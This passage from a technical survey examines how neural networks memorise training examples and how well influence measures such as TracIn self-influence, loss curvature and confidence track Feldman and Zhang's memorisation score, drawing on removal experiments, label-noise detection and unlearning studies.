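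Most memorised pictures don't appear in any pair. On CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 of the 18,099 memorised pictures help a test picture by at least 0.15, the threshold for counting a pair. One reason is that the test set is small. If every memorised picture came from a subpopulation with frequency $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set, the 10,000 test pictures would include only about 3,600 matches. Another reason is that some memorised pictures are outliers or have wrong labels, and others may help by less than the threshold.

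### How much accuracy depends on these pairs

Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training pictures in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, a loss of about 238 correct predictions. These account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so removing the training pictures had almost no effect on the other 9,112 test pictures.

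Removing at most 1,015 selected pictures lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which is a large drop for so few pictures. Removing 15,000 random ones, as in the 70% subsets, lowered it by about 3.8 points.

But Feldman and Zhang selected those training pictures for their effect on this particular test set. With new test pictures, the same training pictures would probably have fewer close matches, and removing them would lower accuracy less. Other memorised pictures would have matches instead.

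When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-duplicates or came from a set of photos taken together. CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates because of how its creators collected the data. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and in most of those pairs the pictures looked very similar but didn't come from the same set. These weaker pairs are better evidence for the theory, because recognising a second copy of a training picture is a very limited kind of generalisation. Feldman and Zhang don't report how much accuracy would fall if only the training pictures from the pairs below 0.4 were missing.

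If memorisation mainly helps with rare kinds of example, limiting it should do the most harm there, and average accuracy could hide the loss. Feldman and Zhang expect techniques that limit memorisation to lower accuracy disproportionately on under-represented subpopulations, and note that other researchers have already found this with differential privacy.

### A removal test with a different result

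In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) also removed ImageNet pictures and retrained a ResNet-50. They ranked the pictures by self-influence, which they estimated with influence functions, and removed equal percentages from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Removing pictures with low self-influence lowered accuracy more than removing those with high self-influence. They concluded that, in this setting, generalisation from typical pictures adds more value than memorisation.

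| | Feldman and Zhang | Schioppa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network and data | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
| Score | Memorisation score from 2,000 networks | Influence-function self-influence from one trained network |
| Comparison | High scores against random pictures | High scores against low scores |
| Larger loss of accuracy | Removing high scores | Removing low scores |

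The studies used the same architecture and dataset, so those are unlikely to explain the difference. They made different comparisons, but that doesn't fully explain it either. If the effects of removing pictures simply added up, then by Feldman and Zhang's figures, removing the same number of pictures with scores below 0.3 would lose about 2.2 points. That is less than the 3.4 points for memorised pictures, so the low-scoring pictures should have been safer to remove.

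The effects of removing individual pictures don't have to add up, though. Removing a third of the pictures at random leaves about two thirds of each large subpopulation. Removing the most typical pictures takes many from the same subpopulations, and could leave too few to learn from, even if each picture might be dispensable by itself.

The difference in scores probably matters even more. Schioppa and colleagues use the gradients of the finished network, and only in the directions in which the loss curves most. A picture that the network memorised can have a tiny gradient by then, and therefore a low self-influence, like example D in the earlier four-example model. A picture that the network never fitted still has a large gradient, so it can have a high self-influence despite a low memorisation score. The pictures with the highest self-influence were often mislabelled or ambiguous, with cluttered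 backgrounds, so some may have been of little use for training. In the pictures with the lowest self-influence, the labelled object usually filled most of the frame.

The two results therefore don't contradict each other directly. To settle the question, someone would need to compute both scores on the same training set and, for each score, remove equal numbers of high-scoring, low-scoring and random pictures. Feldman and Zhang cite a related finding by Toneva and colleagues that examples a network never forgets during training tend to contribute little to accuracy. This suggests that easy examples are often dispensable, at least when enough of them remain.

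Schioppa and colleagues also used self-influence to choose training data for German-to-English translation. They scored 100 million noisy sentence pairs from the web and trained new models on those with the lowest scores. The table gives translation quality in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| All sentence pairs | 17.8 |
| Lowest 10% by self-influence | 30.8 |
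| Lowest 5% | 30.3 |
| Lowest 1% | 19.6 |

Here, discarding examples with high self-influence helped a great deal. Many web pairs are not translations, and one high-scoring pair matched "View Public Profile" with "The time now is 01:18 pm." But the lowest 1% consisted mostly of very short phrases, such as "Statistics Switzerland", and the team suspects these were too simple to teach useful patterns. The model that supplied the scores had trained on a different dataset, so it can't have memorised these pairs during training. Self-influence here measured how badly the pairs fitted what the model had already learned.

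### Removing an example and removing its kind

A typical example can have almost no influence even when the network depends heavily on examples like it. Triantafillou and colleagues draw a related distinction in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effects of some training data from a trained model. They call removing the effect of specific examples "untraining", and removing everything the model learned about that kind of example "unlearning".

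Let $S$ be the examples that someone asks to remove, and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the training examples of the same concept or behaviour. With a training set $D$ and a training procedure $A$, each goal has its own target:

$$\text{untraining: } A(D \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

Suppose $S$ contains ten ordinary tabbies from a training set with 5,000 cats. Untraining $S$ should barely change the model, because the other cats are enough to learn from. Unlearning cats would require a large change, because the target is a model that never trained on any cat. If $S$ contains all 5,000 cats, the two targets are the same.

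If someone wants their photographs removed for privacy, untraining is enough, even if the model still classifies them correctly. But untraining a few demonstrations of a dangerous ability may do nothing to remove that ability. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the user had found only some of the corrupted training data. They also point out that a standard privacy test, which checks whether an example was in the training set, can't establish that unlearning worked, because it might find no trace of the ten tabbies while the model still recognises cats.

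Leave-one-out influence measures the effect of removing one example from training, so searching for high-influence pairs captures only the part of generalisation that depends on individual training pictures. Removing a large group of typical pictures comes closer to making the model unlearn that kind of picture.

Unlearning has no clear target for some abilities. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a network can learn from almost any picture, so there is no natural set of examples to leave out of training.

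### When memorising replaces learning

According to the theory, the hairless cat is worth memorising because the rest of the data doesn't predict its label. Sometimes the rest of the data contains a pattern that would predict an example's label, but the network learns a different pattern and memorises the exceptions to it. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem when the learned pattern is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but not in general.

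In the main example, a network must distinguish cows from camels. Most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background predicts the label for most pictures. In the mathematical version, each example has a core feature (the animal), a spurious feature (the background) and random features that identify the individual example. In the simulation, the background matches the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. The background feature also has a larger scale than the core feature, so gradient descent learns it faster.

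Without the random features, the network first learns to rely on the background and misclassifies cows on sand. It can fit these exceptions only by relying on the animal instead, and once it does, it also classifies new pictures correctly.

With the random features, the network can memorise each example of a cow on sand by its individual details. The training loss then falls to zero before the network has learned much about the animal, leaving no error to drive further learning.

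Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with very large training sets, under certain conditions on the number of random features and the scale of the background feature. The model reaches perfect training accuracy with or without random features. It classifies new examples correctly when there are no random features, but adding them makes its predictions follow the background, which is no better than guessing on the paper's test data.

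So the spurious correlation is much more harmful when the network can memorise the exceptions. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which compares learners with the best possible one and assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. In the cow example, the distribution changes and a better rule is available. A cow on sand can have as high a memorisation score as the hairless cat, so the score doesn't show whether memorising was necessary.

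A similar pattern appeared in Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds are shown on water and most land birds on land. Birds on the unusual background had higher self-influence, as estimated with TRAK, another method that avoids leave-one-out retraining.

The proposed remedy, memorisation-aware training (MAT), uses predictions for each picture from an auxiliary model that hasn't trained on that picture. This model tends to rely on the background. During training, MAT adds the logarithms of the auxiliary model's adjusted probabilities to the main network's outputs. The combined prediction is already good for a water bird on water, so the main network has little left to learn. For a water bird on land, the combined prediction starts out wrong, and the main network has to learn something that corrects it.

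| Dataset and training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds, MAT | 90.4% | 88.1% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces), ordinary | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| CelebA, MAT | 92.4% | 90.5% |

MAT greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but somewhat lowered average accuracy. On Waterbirds, it also lowered self-influence and made it more similar across groups. That fits the explanation, but MAT also changes how much the network learns from each group, so the experiment can't show that reducing memorisation caused the improvement.

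Bayat and colleagues don't think that memorisation is always harmful. They also trained models to fit a curve through points with noisy labels, and varied the size of the random features:

- **Small random features.** The model learned the true curve and used the random features to fit the noise at each training point. Its predictions for new points stayed close to the curve.
- **Larger random features.** The model relied on them so heavily that it learned the curve only partly.
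- **No random features.** The model had to bend the curve itself to pass through the noisy points, and did badly on new ones.

They describe the case with small random features as one where memorisation benefits generalisation, but their experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that memorising the noise did no harm.

*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2021) sorts training examples into ten groups by estimated influence, from most harmful to most helpful, and measures how each group affects the model's complexity. The most helpful and the most harmful examples both made the model more complex, but only the helpful ones improved generalisation. A measure of how strongly an example affects the model would therefore need additional information, such as cross-influence, to distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

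### Giving and receiving influence

So far, most of the evidence for cross-influence has come from retraining. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (Sundararajan and Krichene, 2022) uses TracIn to examine whether people who contribute data to a model benefit from it about as much as they help others. A person's outflow is the total influence of their training data on predictions for other people, and their inflow is the total influence of other people's data on predictions for them, so neither includes self-influence.

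These totals don't require the full influence matrix. Because TracIn is a sum of dot products, the gradients of all the predictions can be added together first. If each training step uses one example, the total influence of $z$ on a set of predictions $Z'$ is

$$\sum_{z' \in Z'} \mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t \, g_t(z) \cdot \left( \sum_{z' \in Z'} g_t(z') \right)$$

The sum in brackets is the same for every training example, so it needs computing only once per step. But a total doesn't show whether an example helps one prediction a lot or many predictions slightly.

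Sundararajan and Krichene prove that each person's expected inflow equals their expected outflow if the training data and the later predictions come from the same distribution and each step uses fresh examples. The proof relies on the symmetry of the dot product, so the balance is partly a property of TracIn. It also depends on the learning method, since in a nearest-neighbour method someone with very unusual data can benefit from other people's examples without being among anyone else's nearest neighbours.

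Inflow and outflow were strongly correlated on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings from 943 people. The correlation was 0.89 for one random split into training and test data, and 0.97 when averaged over ten splits. On average, everyone benefited from other people's data, but 11.1% of people had a negative outflow, meaning their ratings made predictions for others slightly worse, possibly because their tastes were atypical.

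In a breast cancer dataset of 569 people, one case had a very large negative inflow and outflow. It was the hardest to classify, with an average loss more than twice the next largest. Its gradients were large and tended to point against those of the other cases, so training on it made the other predictions worse, and training on the others made its prediction worse. A hard example can therefore have large cross-influence without improving predictions on other examples.

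Leave-one-out retraining only weakly confirms the balance. On MovieLens, its results varied so much between splits that Sundararajan and Krichene didn't use them to measure the balance. TracIn's totals were far more stable, but stable estimates can still be wrong. The table compares the two methods on the two smaller health datasets. Each person's ratio is the smaller of their inflow and outflow divided by the larger, so 1 would be a perfect balance. The table gives the ratio that 75% of people met or exceeded.

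| Dataset | TracIn | Leave-one-out retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Breast cancer | 0.93 | 0.48 |

The lower values for retraining could reflect noise, real imbalances that TracIn's symmetry hides, or both.

Training for too long also lowered the ratio under TracIn. When the diabetes model was trained for 1,000 steps instead of 200, the ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.20, although the model's loss on new data rose by only about 1%. The researchers suggest that individual gradients remained large but cancelled each other out, so TracIn kept adding large positive and negative contributions to people's totals while the model barely changed.

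### Average cross-influence during training

Researchers can also study whether training on one example generally helps with the others, rather than looking for individual pairs. In *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent the training set as a graph. The weight $w_{ij}$ of the arrow from example $i$ to example $j$ measures how training on $i$ affects the loss on $j$. They estimate the weights by simulating changes to the training batches and fitting slopes to the resulting changes in loss. The weights $w_{ij}$ and $w_{ji}$ can differ, whereas TracInCP gives the same score in both directions.

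One measure averages the influence each example receives from the others, then averages the results over all examples. This overall average provably bounds generalisation under certain assumptions, and in experiments it correlated strongly with test accuracy when some training labels were wrong. It could therefore indicate how good a model is before it is tested.

The correlation is plausible because training on a cat labelled "chair" undoes some of what the network learns from correctly labelled cats. More wrong labels should lower both the average cross-influence and test accuracy. The correlation might therefore be weaker among networks trained on clean data, which has less of this conflict.

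This average can be informative even if nearly all leave-one-out cross-influences are zero, because an early training step on one tabby can still lower the loss on many other cats. The graph records these effects as the network learns.

One example's influence on another can also change during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) predicts that this influence can peak sharply or change sign when a network moves from one stage of learning to the next, and confirms this in a toy model. For example, a picture of a dog might help a network recognise cats while it is learning what animals look like, then hinder it once it has to tell the two apart. TracIn adds these effects, so the dog picture's total cross-influence on a cat picture could be close to zero even though it was large at both stages.

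## How closely does TracIn self-influence track memorisation?

Little direct evidence shows that TracIn self-influence and the memorisation score rank examples in roughly the same order, though there is good reason to expect that they do. The best-known test of TracIn self-influence uses it to find wrong labels, which a network may or may not have memorised. An experiment that measured a form of memorisation found a weak correlation on one dataset and no notable correlation on two others. The most encouraging evidence comes from related measures, such as the average probability that a network gives to an example's label during training.

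### Why they should agree, and how they differ

TracIn self-influence adds up an example's squared gradient norms over the checkpoints. As in the earlier four-example model, an ordinary tabby's gradient shrinks early because other pictures help the network fit it. Other pictures help little with the hairless cat, so its gradient stays large for longer. Networks trained without the hairless cat misclassify it for the same reason, so it has a high memorisation score. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* supports this argument. How late a network permanently learned an example correlated moderately with the original memorisation score and well with Feldman and Zhang's estimates of it.

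The memorisation score counts correct predictions, so it can't exceed 1, whereas TracIn uses loss and has no upper limit. Suppose networks always classify a picture correctly, whether or not they were trained on it, but give the correct class a probability of only 0.6. The picture's memorisation score is zero, but its gradient stays sizeable throughout training.

Feldman and Zhang's scores also average over thousands of networks, while people usually compute TracIn from a single run. If half of all networks can predict a picture's label without training on it, the picture's memorisation score is about 0.5. In any one run, the picture's gradient may shrink early or late, depending on the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Averaging TracIn over several runs would reduce this variation but require more training.

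The third difference is that TracIn follows a network that trained on the example, whereas the memorisation score also needs networks that didn't. Gradients are a limited guide to what those other networks would do. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) tested how well gradient-based scores predict the effect of training a finished model a little further. First-order methods, which use gradients without a curvature correction, were sometimes accurate, but became less so as the further training continued. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) warns that attribution methods that need little computation can explain the predictions of deep networks poorly.

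The two measures differ most on examples that the network never fits. The table below gives invented probabilities for four of the earlier pictures at three checkpoints. The calculation uses last-layer gradients and assumes two possible labels, equal weights and inputs of length 1, so each checkpoint adds $2(1-p)^2$ to the self-influence, where $p$ is the label's probability at that checkpoint.

| Picture | Probability of its label | TracIn self-influence | Memorisation score |
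|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0.90, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Hairless cat | 0.10, 0.50, 0.95 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| Cat labelled "chair" | 0.02, 0.10, 0.90 | 3.56 | 0.90 |
| Blurred picture | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 2.98 | 0.05 |

Self-influence ranks the blurred picture above the hairless cat, although the network memorised only the hairless cat. We could catch this error by checking which training examples the network still misclassifies after training.

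### Finding wrong labels

Pruthi and colleagues evaluated TracIn self-influence by how well it finds mislabelled examples. They trained a network on correctly labelled data, then changed the labels of 10% of the training examples to the wrong label to which the network gave the highest probability, to imitate realistic mistakes. They trained a new network on the altered data and ranked all the examples by self-influence. Mislabelled examples should rank near the top because they are outliers and training on them lowers the loss on their own wrong labels.

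On CIFAR-10, the top 20% of the TracIn ranking (10,000 pictures) contained more than 80% of the 5,000 wrong labels. A random ranking would have put 20% of them there. Influence functions and representer points, a method that explains a prediction as a sum of contributions from training examples, each put less than 50% there. Correcting the labels found with TracIn also improved test accuracy more than correcting those found with the other two methods. TracIn also did better than the other methods on MNIST, where its step-by-step version found wrong labels slightly sooner than TracInCP.

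This makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, and *dattri* (2024), a software library of attribution methods, describes self-influence as the basis for using such methods to find noisy labels. But the test checks whether a label was altered, not whether the network memorised it. It also ignores the order of the correctly labelled examples, so it can't show whether the hairless cat ranks above the tabby. A ranking that followed the memorisation score perfectly would put many rare but correctly labelled pictures near the top, which would lower its score on the test.

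The network can only have memorised the mislabelled examples that it fitted. The CIFAR-10 network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it got only about 200 wrong. Even if all of those were altered labels, it fitted about 4,800 of the 5,000 altered labels. It probably memorised most of these, since training on the other pictures would usually have led it to predict the original label.

The MNIST network fitted only 89.94% of its training labels. Fitting every correct label and no altered ones would give 90%, so the result is consistent with leaving most of the altered labels unfitted. Pruthi and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for correct and altered labels, so this is an inference. A network that fitted 95% of the correct labels and 44% of the altered ones would have about the same overall accuracy.

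The test accuracy of 89.95% could support either reading. If the test labels had the same kind of errors, the lack of a gap would mean an average memorisation score of about zero. If the test labels were all correct, the network made many mistakes on ordinary digits, and it may have fitted more of the wrong labels.

If the MNIST network didn't fit most of the wrong labels, then TracIn found mislabelled examples that the network hadn't memorised, while on CIFAR-10 it found ones that had been memorised. Success at finding wrong labels would then not be evidence about memorisation, because a wrong label produces large gradients whether or not the network memorises it.

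A better version of the test makes sure that the network fits the wrong labels. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy changed some labels at random, deliberately overfitted a network to the result, and ranked the examples by how sharply the loss curves when the picture changes slightly. With 1% of CIFAR-10 labels changed, a mislabelled picture had a 97.4% chance of ranking above a correctly labelled one, compared with 92.4% for confident learning, an established way to find label errors. With 10% changed, the two methods were about equal, at 92.9% for curvature and 93.4% for confident learning. Curvature is therefore high for examples that the network almost certainly memorised, but this still doesn't test the ranking of correctly labelled pictures.

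### Planting a letter in one image

In *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) compared TracIn self-influence with a direct measure of a different kind of memorisation. They were concerned about privacy, for example when a patient's name is accidentally left on one X-ray in a training set. To imitate this, they added a letter "A", five pixels by five, to the corner of a single training image. No other image contained the letter, so anything the network learned about it must have come from that image.

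They then showed the trained network images from an unrelated dataset in three versions: unchanged, with the letter, and with a random patch in the same place. Their score is

$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x_A)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(f(x) \,\|\, f(x_r)\right)\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities for the unchanged image, $x_A$ is the image with the letter and $x_r$ is the image with a random patch. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. A positive $M$ means the letter changes the output more than a random patch does, so the network has memorised it. In a check on MNIST, $M$ was positive for eight of the 15 networks trained with the letter and for none of the 15 trained without it.

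To compare this score with TracIn, Hartley and Tsaftaris computed the self-influence of every training image from ten checkpoints. They picked the 15 images with the highest values and the 15 with the lowest, and trained 30 networks, each with the letter planted in one of these images. On MNIST, the correlation between self-influence and $M$ was 0.43. They found no strong correlation on CIFAR-10 or on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On those datasets, networks often memorised the letter even in images with low self-influence.

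Even the MNIST correlation of 0.43 is weak, since it means self-influence accounts for about 18% of the variation in $M$. With only 30 images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Choosing images from the two extremes also tends to produce a stronger correlation than random sampling would.

However, these experiments measured memorisation of a feature, while Feldman's score measures memorisation of a label. A network can recognise an ordinary 7 from its shape, without memorising its label, and still react to the letter in the corner. It can also memorise the label of an unusual 7 without reacting to the letter. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't show that TracIn self-influence fails to track label memorisation.

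The follow-up paper, *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022), reports the same correlations and gives two further reasons why they might be low. One is that planting the letter can change an image's self-influence. Hartley and Tsaftaris tested this on only two MNIST images, those with the highest and lowest self-influence, by planting the letter and retraining with the same random seed. Both values rose to $7.5 \times 10^4$, the lowest from $1.0 \times 10^{-13}$ and the highest from $6.6 \times 10^4$. The correlations used values from before the letter was added, which may have been a poor measure of how the network learned from the altered images.

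The other reason is that memorisation depends partly on chance. When Hartley and Tsaftaris repeated the training with different random seeds, the network memorised the letter in some runs and not in others. The correlation test used only one network per image, so this noise would weaken any correlation with self-influence.

Hartley and Tsaftaris suggest two explanations for the results on the harder datasets. The network may take a shortcut, because fitting the letter is easier than learning what the picture shows. Or TracIn may not identify the examples that are easiest to memorise when images have more complex features. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would be a real problem for TracIn.

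### Does it matter that TracIn often uses only the last layer?

The CIFAR-10 test for wrong labels used gradients from the last layer only, as many applications of TracIn do to save computation. Feldman and Zhang tried a similar shortcut for the memorisation score. They trained a ResNet-50 on the whole of CIFAR-100 and kept its representation of each picture, the list of numbers that enters the last layer. They then trained 4,000 new last layers on random 70% subsets of these representations, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This was 720 times faster than training the full network each time, but almost all of the memorisation disappeared:

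| | Full network retrained | Only the last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples scoring above 0.25 | 18,099 | 38 |
| Average test accuracy | 72.3% | 75.8% |

The shortcut fails because the earlier layers trained on every picture. Leaving the hairless cat out of a subset doesn't remove its effect on those layers, which have already learned to represent it similarly to other cats. A new last layer can therefore classify it correctly without training on it. The test accuracy fits this explanation, since it almost equals the 75.9% of the original network, which trained on all the data. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer.

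Last-layer TracIn may still detect memorisation. Their shortcut starts from a finished representation, whereas TracIn can use checkpoints from before the earlier layers have fitted the hairless cat. The last-layer gradient at such a checkpoint depends on the predicted probabilities, which depend on every layer, so it can be large for a picture that the network will later memorise in its earlier layers. TracIn's success at finding wrong labels on CIFAR-10, most of which the network fitted, is consistent with this.

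But the choice of checkpoints becomes more important. By late training, the hairless cat's representation resembles those of other cats, its label has a high probability and its last-layer gradient is small. TracIn computed only from late checkpoints would have much the same problem as Feldman and Zhang's shortcut. A high last-layer score also doesn't mean that the network stored what it memorised in the last layer.

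Cross-influence may be affected more, because the last-layer formula multiplies by the similarity between two pictures' representations. Late in training, the hairless cat could appear to influence many ordinary cats. Feldman and Zhang's shortcut had a comparable problem. It found 457 high-influence pairs of training and test pictures, but most didn't look alike.

### Self-influence in text classification

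Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, also measured memorisation by self-influence, but calculated it with influence functions. Their score estimates how much the probability of an example's label would fall if the example had slightly less weight in training. They applied it to three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions by topic. For each task, they fine-tuned only the last two layers and the output layer of DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text.

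The examples with high self-influence were atypical. In the film reviews, human annotators had marked each phrase as positive or negative, so Zheng and Jiang could measure this:

| Reviews | Positive phrases in negative reviews | Positive phrases in positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by self-influence | 35.8% | 74.0% |
| All | 23.2% | 86.4% |
| Bottom 10% by self-influence | 14.9% | 94.5% |

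They also divided each example's score among its words. The words with the largest shares, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review, tended to point to the wrong label. The usual patterns would mislabel that review, so the model had to memorise it.

Removing the 30% of film reviews with the highest self-influence lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The pattern was the same on the other two tasks and on CIFAR-10. Zheng and Jiang take the CIFAR-10 result as confirmation that their score works like Feldman and Zhang's, which had the same effect in removal tests. This is only weak confirmation, because they didn't compare the two scores example by example, and two scores can both rank useful examples highly without ranking the same ones highly.

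Rankings of the film reviews were almost identical across three runs with different random seeds, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But each run started from the same pretrained model and changed only its upper layers, so networks trained from scratch may agree less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that influence functions estimate memorisation less accurately in deep networks. Zheng and Jiang suggest TracIn as a faster alternative that avoids the Hessian.

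### Related measures and the memorisation score

Several studies have compared other low-compute measures with memorisation scores example by example, and TracIn self-influence should be tested the same way. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, tested six measures. Four are averages over training of the probability of the correct label (confidence), the highest probability of any label, how evenly the probabilities are spread (entropy), and whether the prediction is right. The fifth is the loss curvature that Garg and colleagues used. The sixth, holdout retraining, trains the finished network further on test data and records how much its predictions for each training example change.

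The table gives the absolute value of each rank correlation with the memorisation score. The last column gives the extra computing time on CIFAR-100, as a percentage of the time it takes to train the network once.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.91 | 8% |
| Correct predictions | 0.71 | 0.89 | 7% |
| Highest probability | 0.76 | 0.87 | 9% |
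| Entropy | 0.75 | 0.80 | 12% |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 | 243% |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 | 3% |

Confidence tracked the memorisation score most closely on both datasets. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) had already reported a strong negative correlation between a confidence measure and memorisation.

Zhao and Triantafillou applied these measures to machine unlearning. They used each one to sort the examples to be removed into groups with low, medium and high memorisation, and then removed one group at a time. All three measures they tried this way improved the results, but the one that matched memorisation most closely wasn't always the most useful. For example, with one unlearning method on CIFAR-100, holdout retraining led to a score of 0.966 out of 1, and confidence led to 0.890. Success in an application, whether unlearning or finding wrong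 labels, is therefore poor evidence that a measure tracks memorisation.

Other studies compared their own measures with Feldman and Zhang's published scores. Garg and colleagues used loss curvature averaged over training. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) used curvature at the end of training, averaged over 1,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 100 for ImageNet. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) used the total loss on each example over training. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) measured how well the other training examples surround each example in the network's output space.

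| Study | Measure | Agreement with the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Loss curvature during training | Cosine similarity of 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet |
| Ravikumar and colleagues (2024) | Loss curvature at the end of training | Roughly linear trend across 50 groups of examples |
| Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) | Accumulated loss | High cosine similarity |
| *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* | Coverage by other examples | Negative rank correlation on CIFAR-100 |

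The cosine similarities are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. The scores being compared are rarely negative, and two unrelated lists of non-negative numbers can still have a fairly high cosine similarity. Suppose that 30% of examples have a memorisation score of 1 and the rest have 0. A useless measure that gave every example the same positive value would have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$ with these scores.

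The problem is worse for the most memorised examples. Garg and colleagues report a similarity of 0.90 for the 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with the highest memorisation scores. These scores are presumably all close to 1, so the useless measure would do even better. The rank correlation of 0.70 that Zhao and Triantafillou found for curvature on CIFAR-100 is more informative.

The linear trend in the 2024 study is also limited evidence about individual examples. Ravikumar and colleagues grouped the pictures by memorisation score and plotted each group's average score against its highest curvature. Groups can fall close to a straight line even when the curvatures within each group vary widely.

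Some of the disagreement may come from the memorisation scores. When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 pictures with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels. Feldman and Zhang's scores don't pick out these duplicates. However, a network can't give identical pictures different labels, so it must fail to fit at least one picture in each pair, and high curvature doesn't show that it memorised both.

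### What the related measures imply for TracIn

None of these comparisons includes TracIn self-influence, but the result for confidence is relevant to the last-layer version. At one checkpoint, last-layer self-influence is $\lVert p - y \rVert^2$ times the squared length of the layer's input. Here $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ is a list with 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. If there are $K$ labels and the given one has probability $p_y$, then

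$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\leq\; \lVert p - y \rVert^2 \;\leq\; 2(1-p_y)^2$$

The lower limit applies when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other labels, and the upper limit when it is all on one of them. For CIFAR-100, $\lVert p - y \rVert^2$ is therefore between 1.01 and 2 times $(1-p_y)^2$, so confidence largely determines it. If the inputs have similar lengths and the checkpoints cover most of training, last-layer self-influence should rank examples much as average confidence does, and confidence had a rank correlation of 0.91 with memorisation. This argument is indirect, and it is weaker for whole-network gradients, whose size depends on more than the predicted probabilities.

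*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* proposes a measure closer to whole-network TracIn. The measure accumulates gradients over training, but takes them with respect to the picture's pixels instead of the network's parameters. It is also motivated by the observation that networks learn highly memorised examples later.

A lemma in the 2025 paper by Ravikumar and colleagues relates the two kinds of gradient. For a single picture $x$ and a network whose first layer has weights $W_1$, it reduces to

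$$\lVert \nabla_x \ell \rVert \;\leq\; \frac{\lVert W_1 \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} \, \lVert \nabla_w \ell \rVert$$

If training on a picture would barely change the parameters, slightly changing its pixels would barely change the loss, as long as the first-layer weights aren't too large. Ravikumar and colleagues define a picture's learning time as the first step at which its average squared pixel gradient falls below a threshold. Under assumptions about the stability and convergence of training, they prove that a group of examples with a short average learning time must have a low average memorisation score. They also prove that accumulated loss limits the average learning time, and use this to justify estimating memorisation from accumulated loss.

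Loss curvature computed from one trained network has less theoretical support. The 2024 paper proves that curvature limits the memorisation score, but the theorem uses the curvature of networks trained without the example, and a measure that takes little compute is meant to avoid training those networks. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves a similar result for image generators under different assumptions, also using the curvature of a model trained without the example.

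The results on learning time and accumulated loss show that examples the network learns early can't be highly memorised on average, but examples it learns late or never, like the blurred picture, may still have low memorisation scores. If this carries over to TracIn through the lemma, low self-influence at checkpoints throughout training is better evidence that a network didn't memorise an example than high self-influence is that it did.

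## What can make a self-influence score misleading?

Low TracIn self-influence throughout training suggests that a network didn't memorise an example. But near-duplicates can also make the score low, even for text that the network can partly reproduce. A high score has several possible causes besides memorisation, and it depends on the checkpoints, layers and random seeds used to compute it.

### Near-duplicates

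Meeus and colleagues designed their experiment with 1,000 GPT-Neo models to test how near-duplicates affect self-influence. Of their 1,500 question-and-answer records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 records, each in five versions. One version kept the original answer, and the other four each had one token (a word or part of a word) replaced at random.

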